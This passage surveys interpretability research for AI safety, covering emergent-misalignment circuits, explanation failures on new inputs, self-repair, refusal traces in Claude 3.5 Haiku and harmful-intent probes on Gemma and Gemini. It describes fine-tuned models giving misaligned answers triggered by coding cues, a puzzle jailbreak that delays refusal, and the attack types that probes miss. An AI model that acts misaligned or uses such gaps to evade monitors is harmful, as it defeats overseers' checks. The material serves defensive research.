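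Removing a direction is easy to confuse with steering against it. Removal sets the reading along the direction to 0, whether it was 4 or 10. Steering by −6 turns a reading of 4 into −2, but the model can learn to add 6 during training, which cancels the steering. The extra 6 remains when the steering stops. Someone who knows which direction controls misalignment can therefore make it worse by steering against that direction during training instead of removing it.

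### How many parts are involved

As with refusal, control through a direction is weak evidence about how many components carry the behaviour. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied individual attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned one copy on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards misalignment.

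Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the top fives were random, the chance of even one such head would be about 1 in 1,000. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
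| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This supports the claim that a few parts account for much of the behaviour, since five heads are under 1% of the model's total. They do not account for all of it, because putting the five fine-tuned heads into the original model produced only about a fifth of the full shift in activations for the medical copy and about half for the other two. The heads also pass on changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers, so the parts that learned the behaviour may be elsewhere. The comparison used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

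Counting the features that change suggests a less simple mechanism. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on good or subtly harmful advice and compared them using sparse autoencoders. Between 7% and 27% of the features changed in average activity. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, 7% is more than 9,000. The researchers then examined the 200 features whose activity rose most and the 200 whose activity fell most. The majority had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned things such as conversation structure or the presence of particular words.

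Misalignment may not need thousands of features, because the 7% to 27% includes changes caused by training on good advice, and a small fraction of the features accounted for most of the total change. But with so many changed features, the relevant ones are hard to find by size of change alone. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidates per model by their apparent meaning, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when used for steering. In a model with 27 billion parameters, steering with one feature produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. How much a feature had shifted during fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering, so a single feature can offer a simple way to control the behaviour even if it contributed little to that behaviour in the fine-tuned model.

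### Predicting where misalignment appears

To be useful, a short description such as "the model has adopted a bad persona" should predict what the model will do. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average effect ranged from 0.001 in one model to 0.565 in another, with no clear relation to model size. The model that hardly changed has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have left much of it untouched.

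The standard eight questions gave a fair idea of how misaligned a model was overall, but not of how it misbehaved. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception, and describing the models as having "a bad persona" doesn't capture these differences.

Li and colleagues propose a different short description, that misalignment is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each question was from the average training example. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73, where −1 would mean misalignment always falls as distance grows. They grouped similar questions before averaging, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. In *What Shapes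 Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards.

When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to act evil, a question's distance from the training data had no consistent effect. They take this as evidence against a general evil persona. The result counts against a persona that is equally active on every question, but not against one that becomes more active when a question resembles the training data.

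Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat, and it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With an added instruction to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25.0%. Wang and colleagues had found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the misalignment score on the standard questions close to zero. But some of Dubiński and colleagues' models still misbehaved on prompts with coding cues after further training on 10,000 examples of harmless chat.

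The persona features may reveal such hidden cases. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although their tests found no misalignment at that level. Dubiński and colleagues later trained models on a different mixture, also with 5% insecure code, and these models did give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training data.

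## Tests of explanations on new inputs and after parts are removed

Safety teams need explanations mainly for prompts that nobody has tried, because people have already seen what the model does on the rest. For example, some models passed the standard questions but misbehaved when prompts contained coding cues. Yet researchers mostly develop and check explanations on familiar inputs.

The clearest evidence on whether such explanations hold up on new inputs comes from small networks, because their tasks have known right answers.

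### Simplified copies that stop matching

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early and systematic warning that a simplified model can mislead researchers about how the original handles new inputs. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After "[", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]". They then simplified the models in ways common in interpretability research and compared each simplified copy with its original on new kinds of string.

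The original models handled new arrangements of brackets almost perfectly and got about 75% of answers right on strings nested more deeply than any in training. One type of copy kept only the few directions along which the activations used for attention vary most. With four directions, it gave the same answer as the original on nearly all strings with familiar arrangements, but on new arrangements it disagreed with the original much more often, and the original was usually right.

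A simple case shows how this can happen. The original models seem to compute how deeply nested each position is, then look back for the most recent bracket that opened at the current depth. Suppose a copy tracks only whether the depth is odd or even. In "[ ( )", the two brackets open at depths 1 and 2, and the string ends at depth 1. The most recent bracket that opened at an odd depth is "[", so the copy correctly answers "]". In "[ ( { } )", the string also ends at depth 1, but the most recent bracket that opened at an odd depth is "{", at depth 3. The copy therefore answers "}" instead of "]".

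Friedman and colleagues think their copies failed for a similar reason. The directions that vary most on familiar strings contain coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, while finer detail is in directions that vary less. A copy with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the original could often handle.

Another simplification was wrong in the opposite direction. It replaced each attention pattern with one that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring bracket. This copy matched the original model on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper strings, because the original sometimes scored the right bracket highest but still gave the others enough weight to get the answer wrong. Someone who studied only the copy would have overestimated the original's reliability.

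Friedman's group found similar gaps in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the same function. When they simplified one attention head that seems to copy repeated text, the model's predictions for repeated names stayed the same 75% of the time in Java but as little as 61% of the time in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

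These copies failed on unusual cases, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect of a compressed explanation. The researchers could at least partly identify the cause, though, which is what defenders of reduction would expect. Including deeper strings when making the copies might have fixed some of the failures, but that requires knowing in advance which kinds of input will matter, and an attacker will look for kinds that nobody included.

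### One test score, several rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict how a model would treat new inputs from its internals on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one.

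| String | Kind | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First symbol only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | familiar | valid | valid | valid |
| `()))` | familiar | invalid | invalid | valid |
| `())(` | new | valid | invalid | valid |
| `)(()` | new | valid | invalid | invalid |

In `())(`, the number of opening minus closing parentheses goes 1, 0, −1, 0. It ends at zero, which satisfies the counting rule, but falls below zero at the third symbol, which breaks the nesting rule. The training data contained no strings like this.

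All the models labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, so a test on those strings would have shown almost no difference between them. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 new strings that are valid under the counting rule but invalid under the nesting rule. Sixty-six models labelled every new string valid. Twenty-eight labelled at least 90% of them invalid, but only three labelled them all invalid. Many of the others were somewhere in between. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training examples could alter the result by more than 90 percentage points.

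Penalising large weights led the modular addition network to a general rule. The same kind of penalty made counting more common in models with one or three layers and nesting more common in models with two. What counts as simple apparently depends on the network's design, as with the tasks that Zhou and colleagues studied.

Eighteen single-layer models classified the new strings almost entirely by whether they started with an opening parenthesis. They could not have been doing this on familiar strings, because that rule gets only about 75% of those right. It accepts all the valid strings but also about half of the invalid ones.

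Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the models later learned something better, which overrides it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Two observations support this. Many other single-layer models seemed to go through a similar phase during training, and the shortcut never survived in models trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to remove unused parts. The researchers did not find the circuit itself, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The behaviour is real, but testing the finished models on familiar strings could not have revealed it.

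### Parts that predict a rule but do not carry it out

Li's group found a clue to each model's rule in its attention heads. The model gives its answer at the end of the string, so they measured how much each head attended from there to each symbol. Some heads separated the positions where the running total is below zero from all the others. In `())(`, such a head might attend mainly to the third symbol, or mainly to the other three. A model that only counts has no obvious use for this information, so the researchers guessed that models with such heads would follow the nesting rule.

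They were mostly right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on familiar strings labelled most of the new strings by the nesting rule. But only 68% of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule had one of these heads, so checking for them would miss the other 32%.

The training settings also helped identify nesting models. The researchers compared the settings with the attention heads by calculating how often each would rank a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where guessing scores 0.5. On models set aside for testing, the heads scored 0.85 and the settings alone scored 0.95. When the test models had a combination of settings absent from the predictor's training data, the heads still scored 0.73, but the settings fell to 0.54, about as good as guessing. Looking inside the models was therefore most useful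 when the combination of settings was new.

To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, the researchers made every head attend equally to all the symbols before it, which removes any attention pattern. The effect of this ablation depended on the type of head. Some heads always attend to the positions below zero. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less closely after the ablation, as we would expect if the heads help to apply it. Other heads attend to positions below zero only if the string also ends below zero. On the new strings, which all end at zero, they attend to the harmless positions instead. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation.

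A part of a model can be good evidence that the model follows a rule even though the part works against that rule. Similarly, powerful brakes are good evidence that a vehicle can go fast, although they only slow it down. An explanation that treated the second type of head as the mechanism for nesting would predict the model's answers well but the effects of ablation poorly.

The contrast appears when the researchers sort the heads by their behaviour on new strings. When they sort them by behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tends to weaken the nesting rule. About a quarter of the heads that belong to the second type on familiar strings behave like the first type on new ones. Someone who had studied only familiar strings could not have known which heads were suppressing the rule.

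Ablating these attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so a researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly matter. The effect on familiar strings was also only weakly related to the effect on new ones (correlation 0.24).

A second experiment used 79 models that had learned to turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. In their training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always worked. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", that rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Again, the presence of one kind of attention head predicted which rule a model would use. Of the models that had it, 76% used the grammatical rule. Ablating these heads changed almost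 nothing, so the heads neither carried out the rule nor suppressed it.

Li and colleagues present the reversal in the parentheses task as proof that such cases exist, without claiming that they are common. Their method also needs many models and a short list of candidate rules. A safety team wants to predict behaviour in new situations, but it usually has one model and no such list.

### Features that change under paraphrase

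Researchers usually describe the internals of large language models with features from a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. A transcoder is a similar network that approximates one of the model's blocks instead of reconstructing its activations. If "someone" is changed to "somebody" in a request, one would expect the active features to stay much the same. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested this in five families of open models.

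They compared the 20 most active features before and after a change by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. If the lists share 12 features, they contain 28 different ones between them, and the overlap is 12/28, or about 0.43. A minor change replaces one word with a synonym, a medium change replaces every content word before the word under study, and a major change is a paraphrase written by a language model. The average overlaps across layers were:

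| Model | Explaining network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
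| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means the two lists share about 11 of their 20 features, and 0.13 means about 5. An auditor who read the features to learn what a request was about could get quite a different impression if the request were reworded.

These figures describe a worst case that may not arise from any actual sentence. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations for several paraphrases and drew a box around them, then searched the box for the point with the least overlap. If one paraphrase gives the activation (1, 5) and another gives (3, 2), the box also contains (3, 5), which neither paraphrase produced. With hundreds or thousands of numbers in each activation, nearly all of the box consists of such combinations. Ordinary paraphrases probably change the features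 less than the table suggests.

Because a search may miss the worst point in the box, Ladner and Althoff also calculated a guarantee. For each feature, they worked out the lowest and highest values it can take anywhere in the box. A feature whose lowest value is 4 is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features can reach 4. In a middle layer of GPT-2, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features passed this test. The number that actually stay in the top 20 may be higher, because the calculation assumes that all competing features could reach their highest values at once.

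The researchers also retrained GPT-2's sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the largest error it could make anywhere in the box. This verification-aware training lowered the guaranteed limit on the error by about 90%. It also shortened the explanation by reducing the average number of active features from 74 to 14, though reconstructions of the original sentences became slightly less accurate. But the number of features that stayed active hardly rose from 2 or 3 out of 20.

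Some of this instability comes from the model rather than the explanation. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's computation does. Comparing only the paraphrases that leave the prediction the same would be more informative but still inconclusive, because a model's internal representations can change while its behaviour stays the same. Stable features would be reassuring only if the explanation were also known to be faithful.

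### Adjusting the dictionary to new data

Features may also fit a new kind of text badly because it uses different directions in the model's activations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measured this mismatch and proposed a quick way to reduce it.

Suppose that activations on familiar text lie mostly along the direction (1, 0), which the dictionary has learned. On new text, they lie along (0.8, 0.6) instead. An activation of length 10 is now (8, 6), but the dictionary can represent only the 8, so it loses 36 of the activation's squared length of 100. Changing the dictionary's direction to (0.8, 0.6) removes the loss. Lim and colleagues proved that, in general, the avoidable part of this loss grows with the square of the distance between the directions the dictionary covers and those along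 which the new activations mostly lie.

Their method first rotates the whole dictionary towards the new directions, then adjusts each feature's direction to reconstruct the new activations better. It does not change the part of the autoencoder that decides which features are active and how strongly. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new text and takes half a second for GPT-2. Retraining the autoencoder on 100 million tokens took about 39 minutes.

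The researchers tested the method on text written after the models' training data ended, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. On the falsehood prompts, replacing GPT-2's activations with a transcoder's version changed the model's loss by 0.0473 before the adjustment and by 0.0014 after it. The gain was much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where the change in loss fell only from 0.0652 to 0.0602. The method matched or beat retraining in most comparisons.

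One important measure is how much the model's output changes when researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest. In the GPT-2 test, the rotation alone worsened this score from 0.74 to 0.44, and the score rose to 0.96 only after the second step. An explanation can therefore cover the right directions and still attribute the output to the wrong features.

The same features are active as before, but each now stands for a different direction, so a label written for the old direction may no longer apply. The method also can't be used until the new text has arrived. It could help a company that starts using a model on financial documents, but it offers little protection against a single odd request.

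### When later layers compensate

Even on familiar inputs, ablation can mislead researchers when other parts of the network compensate for the removed part, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers.

Researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport a baseball player played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. They measured how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, and how far that score drops when the layer's output is replaced with its output on an unrelated prompt. The drop should be at least as large as the layer's own contribution, because the replacement also removes whatever later layers used from that output, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

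Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the score of "baseball". When that layer is ablated, a later attention layer adds 4 more than it did before, and some of the last blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lower it by 3 less. The score therefore falls by 3 instead of 10, and the ablated layer looks less than a third as important as it was. In the actual measurements, compensation restored about 70% of the loss in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. It was most regular at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed.

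Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair in several model families, on ordinary text rather than factual questions, when they removed single attention heads. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, though it sometimes more than made up for the lost head's effect.

Models can cope when layers are removed, which is odd because nobody removes layers while a model is in use. An early suggestion was that models learn this from training methods that switch parts off at random. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model coped without being trained that way.

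Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts oppose the signal all the time rather than switching on after ablation, which only removes what they were opposing. They tested this on four chat models judging whether statements were true or false. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, and two in each of the others, accounted for 53% to 57% of the models' preference for the right answer. This is good evidence that a few parts can account for much of a behaviour, though nearly half of the preference came from elsewhere.

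The researchers then varied the signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the opposite signal (λ = −1). If a backup switches on when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it always opposes the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ,

where a and γ are constants and γ is negative. With a = 1 and γ = −3, the part contributes −2 in the normal model, so it works against the right answer. It contributes 1 when the signal is gone and 4 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who compared only the first two cases would see a part apparently coming to the rescue.

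Of 81 later neurons and directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably in this way, and 52 of them opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. If this holds more widely, self-repair would help the case for reduction, because a fixed response is far easier to predict than a network that reorganises itself after every intervention. But these results come from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 candidates because the weights linked them to words such as "true" and "false". They also found the pattern in seven of the ten attention heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence.

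In that circuit, self-repair made the backup heads hard to find by removing one head at a time. The circuit has three main heads and eight known backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked GPT-2's heads by the effect of removing each one alone. This ranking scored 0.60 at telling backups from other heads, on the same scale as before, where guessing scores 0.5. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked the heads by how much more they mattered once the three main heads were removed, the score rose to 0.94.

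The tests described earlier for whether a few parts produce a behaviour have the same weakness. If removing some parts stops only a third of a model's refusals, those parts may be unimportant, or other parts may be compensating for their loss. Removing several parts at once can help to distinguish these possibilities, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Parts that compensate on familiar inputs may also fail to do so on others. Li and colleagues suggest that their models had backups that worked on familiar strings but became unreliable on new ones, which would explain why the same ablation had almost no effect on familiar strings and a large effect on new ones.

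## Simple signals and circuit traces in large models

Most of the networks in the experiments on new inputs and ablation are far smaller than the chat models in everyday use, but companies have also begun to look inside models they sell. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, produced particular answers, including refusals.

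### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the parts of a model influenced one another as it chose one token of one answer. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a transcoder as a more readable substitute for the blocks between the attention layers. Its 30 million features can each contribute to several later layers, and people label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

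The substitute does not match the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes", which hold the difference between the outputs of the real blocks and the features. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much the features miss. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns for that prompt and keep them fixed.

Researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one. Suppose a "harmful request" feature has a strength of 10. It receives 6 from a feature for dangerous chemicals, 2 from a feature for a user's request, −1 from a feature for advertising, and 3 from error nodes. The named features account for 7 of the 10, and the 3 from error nodes is unexplained.

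A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers delete the weak connections and group related features by hand. The reduced graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the same features in that model. In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore does use the two-step route from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", but the graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found several routes working in parallel on almost every prompt.

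Some of these tests are weaker than they look, because the usual intervention holds the early layers at altered values, so the direct effects there are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues put more weight on changes in the model's answer, which are not guaranteed to agree with it.

### Refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but it refuses to write one for using them together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The request doesn't state the danger, so the model has to infer it. Its refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the influences on the word "I". They then ablated the main groups of features in the original model and recorded how its answer changed.

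To look beyond a single request, the researchers made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. They found several dozen features that consistently had a strong influence when the model refused. These features fell loosely into groups with different meanings, which suggested to them a mechanism "more complicated than a single linear binary classifier". They consider this consistent with the cones of refusal directions that others had found in open models.

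The features also suggest how the mechanism formed. Some respond to particular dangers, such as hidden access to a computer system, and are active mostly on ordinary text like that used in the model's original training. They feed into more general features for harmful requests, which are active mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. A dictionary trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suspect that the model first learns about many separate harms and later training connects them to a shared signal for refusal.

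This agrees with the experiments on smaller chat models, in which many kinds of harm led to a similar refusal.

Haiku uses a different mechanism to decline questions that it cannot answer. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people suppress it. The model therefore names a sport when asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan. When it is asked about an invented person called Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features stay active and it replies that it does not know. Researchers made the model invent a sport for Batkin by activating the "known answer" features, but only at strengths well above those in ordinary use. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

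In one jailbreak, refusal failed because Haiku recognised the harmful request too late. The prompt hid a dangerous word in a puzzle, and Haiku solved the puzzle without combining the word and the rest of the prompt into a representation of a harmful request. The relevant features became strongly active only after the model had begun to answer. When the researchers activated one of them earlier, the model could refuse immediately, so the refusal mechanism itself worked.

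The graph alone could not have established this. It includes only active features, so it does not show why the refusal features stayed inactive. An important part of the later change from complying to refusing also happened in the attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed.

### How much of a model the traces explain

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. These cases show that particular mechanisms exist in a large commercial model, but they don't reliably show how common such mechanisms are. The researchers say their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even on fairly simple prompts.

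A faithful account of one answer therefore seems to need a very large graph, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. A simplified graph can still predict the effect of an intervention, which supports the case for reduction. But Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tries to explain a whole model by dividing up its weights instead of its activations. It splits the 24 main weight matrices of a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters into simple pieces. Each piece takes the dot product of the activation with one direction and adds that multiple of a second direction to the output. For example, if the first direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2, 1),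 the dot product is 2, so the piece adds twice the second direction to the output.

The method trains the pieces to add up to the original weights and to be needed on as few inputs as possible. For each input, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs. Removing any combination of the others should then leave the output nearly unchanged. This test is stricter than removing them all at once. Suppose piece A raises a token's score by 3 and piece B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so the method has to count both as needed. It can therefore detect some of the cancelling effects that make ordinary ablation misleading.

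The model had 9,972 pieces in use but needed only about 205 of them, or 2.1%, for each token. A complete account of even this small model would still have to cover nearly 10,000 pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the pieces reproduce the model by how much of its training the original had needed to perform equally well. With every piece switched on, the decomposed model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training. This is a weak test of the explanation, since the pieces then nearly add up to the original weights. When the researchers kept only the pieces the method marked as needed, the figure fell to between 8% and 12%, depending on the cutoff. When they instead removed random amounts of the unneeded pieces, it was 27%.

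These percentages make the gap look larger than it is, because a model improves fastest early in training. In the worst of these cases, the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell from about 6.7% to 4.9%. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier result of 10% for GPT-4 after researchers replaced just one of its layers with a sparse autoencoder's version, though the two models are so different that this is only a rough guide.

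The decomposition also fails under a search for the most damaging combinations of pieces to remove, even when only pieces that the method marked as unneeded can be removed. After 20 steps of this search, the model still produced text that was not entirely nonsensical, but after 160 steps its predictions bore little relation to the original's. The method had evidently missed some of what these pieces do. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition must survive every such search, but they describe this one as "clearly not at all robust" to the longer ones.

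The researchers understood the model well enough to edit part of it by hand and change how it predicted emotions. That is useful evidence that the pieces they identified affect the model's behaviour and are not just labels. But the model is tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the method works on one large enough to refuse harmful requests.

### A simple signal for harmful intent

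Researchers can detect some properties of a request without explaining how the model computes them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two probes for detecting harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. One was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. The other could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder.

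They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful ones contained jailbreaks, and some prompts quoted harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks. A prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing it.

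The researchers scored each probe by how well it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, where random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. No single autoencoder feature separated even the training prompts well. Probes with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on the out-of-distribution ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

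The probe restricted to a few meaningful features coped worse with new data. Smith and colleagues had expected it to cope better, because it should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. One reason for the result is that the autoencoder discards relevant information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when the prompts were familiar, but 0.048 lower on the out-of-distribution set.

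The result therefore counts against sparse autoencoders as a way of finding the concepts that matter for this task. It was one of several disappointments that led DeepMind to give them a lower priority. But it also supports the idea that a model's activations contain a simple, readable signal of harmful intent that persists when the type of prompt changes.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe may be combining many weaker clues. Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. As with any probe, the model may not use the information the probe detects.

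Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect decomposition might not produce a better classifier than a linear probe, because relying on a few concepts doesn't necessarily help with new data. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a gap this large suggested that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. Both could be right, since a decomposition can be useful for exploring a model without being the best way to classify prompts.

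The autoencoder did help with exploration. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this clue before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the success of the linear probe that outperformed it. Goodfire, which has used sparse autoencoders to detect personal information, also argues that tests with clean labels and little change in the data may underestimate these autoencoders.

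*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a monitor with a ranking score of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content. A monitor can easily rely on an incidental clue instead, such as the question marks the DeepMind team found, and a collection of prompts may contain other clues that nobody notices.

### Probes in a deployed product

Google has since used probes in publicly available versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every request with a second language model might double the cost. A probe adds very little to the cost because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed.

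Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with different kinds of prompts from those in the training data. The table compares a simple linear probe, the team's preferred probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as a classifier.

| Input | Linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
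| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that become harmful | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks disguised by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
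| Innocent questions about security | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |

The linear probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its readings over all the tokens. If a harmful request of 1,000 tokens with an average reading of 5 sits among 899,000 tokens of harmless code with a reading of 0, the average for the whole prompt is less than 0.006.

Kramár and colleagues also tried a linear probe that keeps a running average and reports its highest value. It missed only 1.73% of attacks in long prompts, which shows that the information is still present at the relevant tokens. But it also flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and 75.41% of innocent conversations about security. Taking the highest value produces more false alarms in long prompts because there are more chances for a stray high reading.

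The preferred probe passes each activation through a small neural network, then calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and outputs the highest. It is tiny compared with Gemini but more complex than a single direction. In these tests, a very simple reading of the activations detected many attacks, but reliable detection required a more complicated probe and careful choices about the data.

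False alarms matter even at rates below 1%, because attacks are rare. If 100 in every million requests were attacks, a probe that missed 8.58% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of harmless requests would catch about 91 attacks. It would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one flagged request in 78 would be an attack. One remedy is to pass uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide.

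Their findings informed the probes that Google deployed, but the published error rates come from test datasets, not live use. The researchers also say that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. The near-perfect score in the earlier comparison therefore does not carry over to every setting. Detecting attacks is also a harder task, because a request to break into a system may look much like a request to protect one.

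### When the model changes

A developer normally chooses a threshold for a probe, such as the score that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested what happens if the developer updates the model but keeps the old probe and threshold. In 18 comparisons using publicly released models, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

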